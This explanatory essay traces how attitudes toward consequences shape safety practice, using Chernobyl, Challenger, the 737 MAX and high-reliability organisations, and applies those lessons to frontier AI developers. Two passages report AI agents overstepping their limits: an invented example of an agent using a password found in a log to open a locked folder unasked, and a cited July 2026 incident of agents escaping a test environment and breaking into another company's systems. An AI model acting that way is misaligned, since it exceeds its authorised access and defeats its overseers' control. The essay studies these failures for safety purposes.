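# How AI developers' attitudes toward the consequences of their work shape their safety practice

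## What does it mean for an organisation to care about the consequences of its work?

An organisation's attitude toward consequences has three parts: what it treats as its responsibility, how much evidence of safety it wants before it acts, and how it responds to warnings. Engineers, sociologists and accident investigators have studied these attitudes for decades in fields where one mistake can kill many people, such as nuclear power, spaceflight and aviation. Much of their work starts from disasters that broken equipment alone could not explain. Some of it examines high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are a newer subject of this research.

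Frontier developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of these models now run as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, so they can do damage directly as well as give bad advice. Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which test what it can do (for instance, help someone break into a computer network) and how it behaves. They usually publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and describes its tests, known faults and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards a model must have if it has certain dangerous capabilities. These frameworks differ between companies.

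### An odd result on a Tuesday

An invented example illustrates the three parts. Two frontier developers, Harrow and Linden, each plan to release an agent on a Thursday. On the Tuesday before, a tester at each company runs 400 trials in which the agent tidies up a customer's files. In one trial at each company, the agent comes across a locked folder, finds a password in an old log and uses it to open the folder, although nobody told it to. Each tester repeats the trial twenty times and sees nothing similar.

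At Linden the manager asks the tester to show that the behaviour is real and would hurt a customer. She cannot do that in two days. The manager blames the run on a glitch in the test and adds that customers are supposed to look after their own passwords. Linden releases on Thursday with a system card that gives a pass rate of 99.75% and no description of the failure.

At Harrow, the manager asks the release team to show that the run was harmless. The team cannot do that in two days either, so Harrow postpones the release by a week, warns the customers who have an early version, and asks the tester to present the run to other teams. The likely cause turns out to be a badly worded instruction in the test. Harrow then releases the agent and describes the episode in the system card.

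Both companies had the same evidence and the same two days, and no one at either could prove anything in that time. The burden of proof decided the outcome. Either those who want to proceed must show that it is safe, or those who object must show that it is not, and under a deadline the side with the burden tends to lose. Harrow also followed a precaution norm, a rule or habit of acting against a harm before anyone has proved it likely. Such norms vary in strictness, since no one can prove a complex product perfectly safe. Many AI developers practise iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear in use, so part of the proof comes only after release.

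The companies also differed on responsibility. Linden thought its own ended at the customer's password, while Harrow treated a customer's loss as partly its own. The two testers also learned different things about what happens to people who report bad news. A company can show some of these kinds of care without the others. For example, it may thank its testers warmly and still expect them to prove the danger.

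If the cause was a wording mistake, Harrow lost a week for nothing and Linden's choice did no harm. The next odd run will then seem a little more ordinary to people at Linden, which is the start of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalisation of deviance.

### "Safety culture" after Chernobyl

What separates Harrow from Linden is usually called safety culture, a term that came out of the Chernobyl accident. On 26 April 1986, staff at unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could supply electricity as it slowed down, until the diesel generators started. The reactor's power surged and destroyed the core. Four months later, Soviet scientists explained the accident to more than 500 experts at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) then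 took a week to write the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1.

The group first blamed the operators for "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", whose effects the reactor's design had amplified. It called for a "nuclear safety culture" alongside disciplinary measures, but put the term in quotation marks and did not define it. As the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International has pointed out, the group's account followed the official Soviet position, which stressed human error.

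The term "safety culture" spread before people agreed on what it meant. INSAG's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4), published by the IAEA in 1991, defines it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes nuclear safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". By this definition, safety culture is a virtue that a plant can lack. A wider definition is more useful for comparing companies. It treats safety culture as the shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other goals. Every organisation has a safety culture in this sense, though it may be a bad one.

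INSAG-4 already covers all three parts of the attitude. On responsibility, the group included designers and researchers as well as plant operators, and expected researchers to watch for misuse of their work. On evidence, it wanted staff to stop and think when a problem arises, to avoid shortcuts, and to work under a policy that lets safety override production schedules. On bad news, it asked managers to treat errors mainly as something to learn from, and to discipline gross negligence but never in a way that encourages people to hide mistakes. Safety specialists now call that balance a just culture. Seven years later, IAEA (1998) acknowledged that INSAG-4's definition of safety culture was widely known but that nobody had adequately summarised its practical applications.

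By then the agency had also revised its account of the accident. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, used new Soviet evidence to place more of the blame on the reactor's design and the system around it. A central problem was the control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the chain reaction and are lowered into the core in an emergency shutdown. At Chernobyl most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started downward, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of its channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there briefly sped up. The operators had raised almost all the rods, so the emergency shutdown probably helped to destroy the reactor, although INSAG-7 cautioned that nobody may ever know for certain what started the final surge.

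Engineers had found this fault three years earlier, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief engineering organisation told every plant with this type of reactor that it would limit how far operators could raise the rods, but it never did, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". Several supposed violations in 1986 turned out to break no rule. For example, no regulation at the time forbade running the reactor steadily below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system.

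When the operators could not bring the reactor to the planned power of 700 megawatts, they began the test at 200 and changed the procedure on the spot. INSAG still called their critical actions "most ill judged" and did not retract INSAG-1. But it now also found deficient safety culture among designers, builders and regulators, and described a regulator too weak to resist production pressure, the pressure to meet schedules and maintain output at the expense of time spent on safety. A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA printed as an annex, cited psychological research that found the Chernobyl staff no better or worse than staff at other plants. This is a reason to look for the decisive attitudes more in the organisations than in the characters of the people on shift.

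The revision also shows a weakness in the concept. In 1986 the group attributed the operators' rule-breaking to a lack of safety culture. By 1992 it had withdrawn some of its claims of rule-breaking, but it reached the same diagnosis on wider grounds. An explanation that still applies after the facts change this much can probably be fitted to almost any accident in hindsight. Testing it requires evidence about the culture from before the accident.

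### What lies under the surface

Such evidence is hard to collect because much of a culture is invisible, often even to its members. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), written to advise the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), draws on the work of Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist who divided culture into three layers. Visible practices, which Schein called artifacts, include how people settle conflicts and whom the organisation rewards or punishes. Stated values appear in mission statements, policies and public declarations. Underlying assumptions are beliefs that worked in the past, so members came to take them for granted and can now hardly put them into words. Practices are the easiest layer to change, and assumptions are the hardest.

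Linden may well have a good safety framework on its website, which would be a stated value. Its Tuesday meeting was a visible practice. The underlying assumption might be that odd results are nearly always the test's fault. Everyone at Linden would have learned this from a run of harmless odd results, without anyone deciding on it. Schein advises looking for conflicts between what an organisation does and what it professes, then asking what is driving the behaviour; nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes this advice for nuclear practitioners. Someone studying AI companies can therefore start with a company's published framework, but will learn more from what the company does when following it becomes inconvenient.

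Safety climate, a narrower concept, is what staff say in surveys about how seriously their organisation takes safety. It is the usual measurable stand-in for safety culture. Schein's chapter *Levels of culture* treats climate as a product of the underlying assumptions and warns against equating it with the culture itself. The National Academies committee also said that surveys capture culture only at a surface level and at one moment. It gave the example of a 2023 staff survey by the FAA's aviation safety office, from which officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. Only 37% of the staff had answered, while the US nuclear regulator usually gets 70% or more. Employees who fear retribution have some reason to skip even an anonymous survey, so the reassuring result may partly reflect who did not answer.

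### What happens to the messenger

In *A typology of organisational cultures*, the sociologist Ron Westrum (2004) proposed the more direct approach of watching how information moves within an organisation. He argued that staff learn what their leaders care about from rewards, punishments and symbolic acts, and then handle information accordingly. He distinguished three types of organisational culture.

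| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' main concern | Personal power | Rules and departmental turf | The mission |
| People who bring bad news | "Shot" | Neglected | Trained |
| Responsibility | Shirked | Narrow | Shared |
| After a failure | Scapegoating | Justice | Inquiry |
| Usual response to a warning sign | Suppression | Isolating it, managing the publicity, or a local repair | A repair everywhere, or an inquiry into causes |

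One of Westrum's examples of inquiry is Sturdy Memorial Hospital in Massachusetts. In 1999 an internal audit of 279 prostate biopsies there found 20 wrong diagnoses. The hospital announced an outside audit of about 6,000 more, informed the state authorities and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. It reported no measurable loss of work or income.

Linden belongs in the middle column because nobody there punished the tester or hid her result, but nobody acted on it either. Much the same happened to the Ignalina warning. A generative organisation can still be unsafe. Westrum noted that good information flow helps an organisation reach its goals, whatever they are. A company whose mission is to be first with a new model could share information very well and still release the model too early.

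The number of problems reported in an organisation is not enough to tell which type it is. Westrum discussed Amy Edmondson's comparison of eight hospital departments, in which the department with the most error reports had about ten times as many as the one with the fewest. Nursing supervisors who encouraged openness got more reports. Reported errors are only a share of all errors, and that share probably varies with the culture. So an AI company that discloses many incidents may be more careless than its rivals, or only more candid.

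### From attitude to outcome

The claim that attitudes matter assumes that they shape practice and that practice shapes outcomes. Either assumption may be wrong. Westrum thought both were likely true but admitted that proof was scarce. For example, a 1986 study suggested that cooperation in intensive care units led to fewer deaths, but a follow-up did not support it. There are also three rival explanations for why one organisation behaves more carefully than another.

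Harrow may have been able to wait a week because no rival was about to release a similar agent, and Linden might have waited too in the same position. The National Academies committee observed that companies must make a profit to survive, and that an airline could be completely safe only by not flying. It also pointed to the aluminium maker Alcoa, which combined a remarkable safety record with high profits under its chief executive Paul O'Neill between 1989 and 2000. Alcoa's record is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure determines how safe a company is, though one company does not prove that safety and profit go together.

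Law is harder to separate from attitude, because law can produce an attitude. The IAEA group's report INSAG-4 treats legislation as the national basis of safety culture. But the Soviet Union had many of the right requirements on paper and did not enforce them. Where a regulator does enforce its rules, a company may be careful only because it has to comply, and its conduct is then little evidence of what it would do without them.

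The third rival explanation is that the statements are for show. A company may publish a safety framework to please customers, recruits or legislators, and make its decisions on quite different grounds. INSAG expected everyone in the nuclear industry to read its description of a good safety culture and reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added questions about tangible signs, such as whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available. The same caution applies to a favourable case. Harrow's delay is weak evidence of its attitude until an observer knows what Harrow gave up by waiting a week, whether a law required the delay, and whether Harrow expected outsiders to find out.

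## Why do competent organisations drift into disaster?

Many organisations that caused well-known disasters had detailed safety rules, skilled engineers and managers who thought they were being careful. The sociologist Charles Perrow attributed such failures mainly to the structure of the technology. If he is right, a better attitude toward consequences can help only so much. Diane Vaughan attributed them to people at work getting used to warnings, which would mean that the attitude itself can decay without anyone noticing.

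### Accidents that belong to the system

Perrow developed his theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in one of the plant's reactors stuck open. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the operators' instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. The operators had been trained for the faults they expected but not for this combination, so they acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition, and part of the core melted.

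In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that two properties together make accidents unavoidable. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. For example, a leaking pump might wet a nearby sensor, whose false reading misleads the people trying to fix the pump. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so other departments can carry on while one sorts out a problem. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and engineers can foresee most of the ways it might fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

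Perrow distrusted the obvious remedy of adding safeguards, because every extra alarm or backup is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. People may also check less carefully when they know something else is checking, and managers may use the added protection as a reason to run the system harder. Chernobyl's emergency shutdown, itself a safeguard, probably helped to destroy the reactor. Perrow advised redesigning such systems radically or, where that is impossible, giving them up.

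Researchers who study high-reliability organisations agree that accidents arise from complexity, but many think added controls can help. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that a control reduces risk if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. The dangerous controls are those that someone adds as an afterthought and then allows to diverge from the real system. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because a plant that has run safely for forty years could still have an accident.

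### How damage became acceptable at NASA

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* fits Perrow's theory poorly, because engineers had identified the weak part years before. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission concluded in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) that the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket had failed.

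Each space shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealing each joint. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but in a 1977 test it opened the joint slightly, which could keep the backup ring from sealing. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged, and he drafted further objections in 1978 and 1979. Investigators found no reply to them. Thiokol thought the effect would cause no significant problems, and the shuttle first flew in 1981 with the same basic joint.

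In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan set out the normalisation of deviance, using the history of the space shuttle's booster O-rings. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings. When gas did damage them, engineers and managers investigated, found reasons to think the next flight would be safe, and from then on treated that much damage as normal. The Rogers Commission documented the sequence.

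| When | What engineers found | How Thiokol and NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| 1982 | The secondary ring might not work as a backup | Marshall listed the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle; in March 1983 NASA waived its rule requiring a backup |
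| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches; a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory, so flights continued |
| January 1985, with joints at 53°F (12°C) | Gas got past primary rings and, for the first time, heated a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable" |
| June 1985, inspecting an April flight | One primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; its backup had eroded too | Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for the next six flights and for *Challenger* |

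The last finding should have undermined the 1984 reasoning, because the ring had eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that an analysis that had failed for one type of joint was suspect for the others. Mulloy answered that the leak check before that flight had used too little pressure to expose a bad seal. Checks before later flights used higher pressure.

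The leak check itself caused damage. Technicians tested the seal with compressed air, which blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. When they used 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, one ring in the joints between segments was damaged in nine flights. After NASA raised the pressure to 200, more than half of all flights had damage there. NASA and Thiokol knew about this effect and accepted it to be sure that the joint passed its test. Perrow's warning about safeguards applies here, although his theory does not explain the accident as a whole.

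Some engineers never accepted seal damage as normal. Thiokol's bench tests in 1985 showed that a squeezed O-ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes. In July, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in a memo that another failure like the one in April could cost lives.

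### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. In a teleconference with Marshall that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings would be at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which any had flown. Mulloy objected that they were proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. Someone else pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot behind a primary O-ring.

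Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Then a senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers rejoined the call and recommended launching. When the Rogers Commission asked Lund why he changed his mind, he said that Marshall had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

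The flight record could not have proved that the cold was dangerous. By a count from the Commission's table of flights, all four launches with joints below 65°F had damaged or overheated rings, against 10 of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, a pattern at least this strong would still appear about one time in nine. The bench tests and the heavy soot from the 53°F flight strengthened the case but did not prove it. This uncertainty would have stopped the launch under the usual rule, which required proof that a launch was safe, but it allowed the launch under the reversed rule, which required proof that it was unsafe.

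### What 24 safe flights prove

Mulloy's remark about 24 earlier flights sounds reassuring, but the record supports very little. Suppose that every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)²⁴. The highest loss rate that this record cannot exclude at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance equal to 5%:

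(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So the record was still compatible with a loss rate of nearly 12% per flight. The true rate was probably much lower, but the safe flights alone could not show that.

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. *Reflections on safety* (2024), an essay by a former spacecraft engineer for the OECD's AI policy site, discusses the appendix to the Commission's report in which the physicist Richard Feynman contrasted the two figures. The chance of 24 safe flights was about 79% by the engineers' estimate and almost 100% by the managers', so the clean record was only weak evidence for the managers' figure. To support even the engineers' figure at 95% confidence, NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss. The shuttle programme ended with two losses in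 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5.

The calculation also favours NASA because it assumes that the next flight will resemble the earlier ones. None of those had flown with joints below 53°F, and *Challenger*'s were at about 31°F. Feynman objected to calling the record clean at all, because hot gas on the rings meant that the joint was not working as designed. He saw the flights that survived it as warnings.

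### Did the managers know?

One explanation for such disasters is the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly break a safety rule when they expect the benefits to outweigh the possible consequences. The Rogers Commission partly favoured this explanation. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarises the commission as concluding that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and did not act promptly. Vaughan concluded that the managers were competent and sincerely believed the launch was safe, because years of formal reviews had given them reasons to.

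Some of the testimony supports her. Michael Weeks, the NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver, remembered the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Hardy's refusal to overrule the contractor also seems odd for someone who had decided to gamble. But Weeks signed the waiver less than a week before a launch, and two other NASA officials indicated that its purpose was to let that shuttle fly, which Weeks denied. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Commission was also concerned that NASA had downgraded safety work while pressure for more launches mounted. Production pressure affects which arguments people find convincing, even when nobody deliberately risks lives to meet a schedule.

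The disagreement matters for prevention because penalties may deter people who weigh up whether to break a standard, but they do little to stop people who do not realise that they are breaking one.

Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labour and hierarchical reporting keep safety information from the people who need it, even when nobody means to hide it. Late on the night of the teleconference, Mulloy told the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, that bad weather might keep ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the argument over the O-rings, which he considered resolved at his own level. Aldrich did not know about the launch constraint or its waivers either. The Rogers Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and judged that a launch would have been highly unlikely if the people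 who made the final decision had known all the facts. But it also found that NASA had played down the joint problems in management briefings, which is harder to explain by structural secrecy.

### Columbia and the 737 MAX

NASA redesigned the boosters after 1986, but much of the culture survived. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as normal. The accident board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) cites Vaughan's list of what persisted: demands for businesslike efficiency, production pressure, allegiance to hierarchy and rule-following. It also notes that Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the board's report comparing the two accidents. The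 board's agreement with her is therefore not independent confirmation, although NASA did twice come to accept a kind of damage that later destroyed a shuttle.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, also involved the failure of an outside regulator. When its rival Airbus announced a new model, Boeing chose to modify its existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines costly simulator training. The modified plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change passed an assessment. In both crashes, the sensor data were faulty, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not override it.

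The US regulator, the FAA, had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety analysis and certification work. Barkett and colleagues say that trust built up over decades had replaced independent checking. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers. False assurance also played a part. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing argued the system's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. They also say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities. That makes this case look closer to the amoral calculator than *Challenger* does, although sincere drift and deliberate corner-cutting can both occur in one organisation.

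### The same mechanisms in AI companies?

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms from these cases are already at work in frontier developers. They see production pressure in the competition between companies and between the United States and China, and think it has already shifted the burden of proof to those who urge caution. They see structural secrecy in the separation of safety teams, product teams and leadership, citing researchers who left and complained publicly that products came before safety.

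Barkett and colleagues cite, as an example of false assurance, companies that treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe. By the shuttle calculation, ten releases without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a catastrophe rate of about 26% per release, and a new model may differ from the last as much as a launch in freezing weather differs from one in mild weather. This problem applies to rare catastrophes, since millions of uses give developers a much better record of everyday errors. Barkett and colleagues also cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems belonging to the AI platform Hugging Face.

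Barkett and colleagues consider eroded oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. Developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft. But "erosion" is an odd word for this, since Barkett and colleagues also call AI governance embryonic, and oversight has to exist before it can erode. "Deviance" is a similarly poor fit because it implies a standard to depart from. NASA had a design standard that the damaged O-rings plainly violated, whereas AI developers have few settled standards, so common practice can become the standard from the start. This process is different from drift and may be more dangerous.

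Kroll and colleagues draw on a wider set of disasters, including the 2008 financial crisis. They concentrate on harm from systems already in use and reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, but much of their diagnosis is similar. They describe six "unlearned lessons": organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, constantly rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users.

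Silicon Valley Bank is an example of an organisation dismissing unwelcome news. Its risk staff ran a stress test which showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, and the bank responded by changing the model's assumptions. It collapsed about two and a half years later. Responsibility can also move downward, as it did after an Uber test car killed a person with a bicycle in 2018. The automated system had failed to recognise the victim, but the safety driver faced a charge of negligent homicide. Similarly, the manager at Linden, the invented company in the previous section, shifted responsibility to customers by saying that they should look after their own passwords. In AI, a developer mistakes the safety of a component for the safety of the whole product when it treats a model's test scores, or a filter placed around the model, as proof that the product is safe in use.

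Kroll and colleagues also warn against trying to install a safety culture, the remedy many managers would choose. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they say that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system to load onto an organisation. In their view, culture makes some actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a captain, but people still have to carry them out. Whether the override holds depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss. They note that appointing a devil's advocate has had limited effect in experiments when the dissent was not genuine, and that safety documents can become rituals.

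Kroll and colleagues' more hopeful example is site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep online services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure a service may have. When a team exceeds the limit, delaying new features becomes acceptable. Leaders can often still override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. In the *Challenger* teleconference, by contrast, managers and engineers argued over the limit on the night they needed it. Kroll and colleagues think the budget works mainly because reliability engineers got leaders to commit in advance to putting a long-term reputation for reliability ahead of short-term pressure to ship products. Where safety also conflicts with a company's long-term interests, they say, the commitment has to be imposed from outside, for example by regulation.

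### How far the comparison holds

Investigators studied *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX so thoroughly because they ended badly. As Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. If 100 companies drift and three have a disaster, a researcher who examines only those three will find drift in every case and learn nothing about the other 97. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalised deviance in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to health care, which they take as a sign that the problem is general. The finding also makes drift weak evidence that a company is heading for an accident, unless careful companies drift noticeably less.

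The Air Force's Titan rocket, on which Thiokol based the shuttle's booster, had a similar joint with only one O-ring. In Titan ground tests, gas pressure routinely reached the ring through a single gap in the putty, which the designers had not intended. Someone watching only how Titan's engineers treated this anomaly might have predicted a disaster, but by 1984 more than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure. George Morefield, chief engineer at another company, United Space Boosters, reported Titan's record to Mulloy but thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail.

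Another difference is that engineers could take a booster apart and measure an O-ring, while AI developers often cannot tell whether an odd output is a warning or ordinary behaviour. AI developers also employ many people who study these dangers and publish about them, which NASA and Boeing did not do to the same extent. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help much if the pressures and reporting lines stay the same, but admit that this is hard to verify.

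They also accept that their evidence is equally consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions, and they propose a way to tell the difference. If developers are learning, changes to their safety frameworks would follow new safety findings, whereas if they are drifting, changes would follow competitive events and make the rules more permissive. A company may also relax a rule because evidence showed it was too strict, so applying this test requires examining the reasons for each change as well as its timing.

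## How do some dangerous operations avoid accidents for decades?

Perrow's theory predicts that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have a serious accident, yet some have run for decades without one. In the mid-1980s three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn how: the political scientist Todd La Porte, the organisational psychologist Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, a physicist who had turned to studying technology and society. They observed the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control system and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which ran a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Their work began the study of high-reliability organisations.

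### On the flight deck

An aircraft carrier seems a likely place for accidents. Jets take off and land on one short, moving runway, close to fuelled aircraft and live bombs. Many of the deckhands are about 20 years old, half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes within 40 months. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported that during flight operations on two carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, they saw people of different ranks negotiate almost as equals. The researchers had expected officers to run everything by formal orders. Even the lowest-ranking deckhand had a duty to halt flights at once if he saw danger. Officers might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they did not punish him for being wrong.

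The crew also checked one another constantly. When a jet lands, its tail hook catches a cable attached to braking machinery below deck. The crew must set this machinery for the aircraft's weight. Too heavy a setting can tear out the hook, and too light a one can let the jet roll into the sea. Separate teams set the four machines by hand while up to a dozen people listened in for mistakes. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the *Enterprise*, and no recorded wrong setting had led to the loss of an aircraft.

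This record rules out a loss rate from wrong settings above about 1 in 83,000 landings, by the same calculation used for the shuttle in the previous section. That is far stronger evidence than the shuttle's 24 safe launches. But the Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so the record shows that the whole arrangement worked but not how often it nearly failed.

Reliability also took time. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to crew and equipment. They called the Navy a "can-do" organisation that was reluctant to admit it was not ready. Air traffic controllers worked with more slack and kept aircraft miles apart, so that a small error would rarely be fatal.

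### Five habits

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reviewed the case studies and identified five habits that keep people alert to trouble. Weick and Sutcliffe's book *Managing the Unexpected* uses a fire in New Mexico in May 2000 to show what happens without these habits. Federal crews lit a planned burn of 300 acres at Cerro Grande. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and destroyed 235 homes.

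The first habit is preoccupation with failure, which means treating every small lapse as a possible symptom of something larger. A seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship diverted its airborne planes to bases on shore until someone found the tool, and the next day his commanders praised him at a ceremony. By contrast, the Cerro Grande burn went ahead after four other planned fires nearby had escaped within two weeks.

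Reluctance to simplify means distrusting convenient categories and asking people with different backgrounds to challenge them. The man in charge at Cerro Grande had rated the burn's difficulty on a scale that someone had posted online by mistake. The correct scale would have shown that the burn was too complex for him to direct. Nobody at the five federal agencies involved had noticed the error.

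Sensitivity to operations means watching the work as it happens. Experienced crew members on the carrier listen to the constant radio chatter, which sounds like noise to a visitor, for anything that departs from the routine. Commitment to resilience means preparing to recover from surprises. Most carrier officers can do several jobs, and units normally work below capacity so that they can take over from one another. At Cerro Grande, by contrast, only six people remained to hold the fire after an exhausted crew went home at midnight.

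The fifth habit, deference to expertise, means that in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank. In routine work the ordinary hierarchy applies. The dispatcher for the Cerro Grande burn instead deferred to rank when the head of the burn asked for 20 more firefighters at three in the morning, telling him to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven.

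The evidence that these habits cause reliability is weaker than their fame suggests. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, concedes that most researchers still choose organisations because they seem reliable, so they miss any that have the same habits and fail. The Berkeley group also studied only parts of organisations. PG&E's grid and nuclear plant had impressed the group, but one of the company's gas pipelines later exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, killing eight people. Roberts is also uneasy that "high-reliability organisation" has become a marketing label, which may encourage a company to think its work on reliability is finished.

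### Submarines that must prove they are safe

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies more on documents than on habits. On 10 April 1963, USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. According to Navy testimony to Congress, reproduced by SpaceRef, seawater probably short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew then needed compressed air to force water out of the ballast tanks, but moisture had probably frozen in the air pipes and blocked them.

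The Navy set up SUBSAFE within two months of losing the submarine Thresher. According to NAVSEA, the command responsible for the Navy's ships, the program covers every system that is exposed to seawater or needed to recover from flooding, and it requires records of design, materials, fabrication and testing. Thresher Base, a memorial group, explains that these records must contain "objective quality evidence", trace the metal back to its original composition, and be kept for the submarine's whole life. Auditors check certified submarines, and the Navy controls any work that reopens a certified system.

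This puts the burden of proof on those who want to dive, so a missing record counts against the submarine even if the part is probably sound. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson also credits a division of authority. The manager responsible for cost and schedule may choose only among options that an independent technical authority has accepted, and a third group checks compliance. At Thiokol in 1986, by contrast, managers could overrule the engineers in a half-hour discussion.

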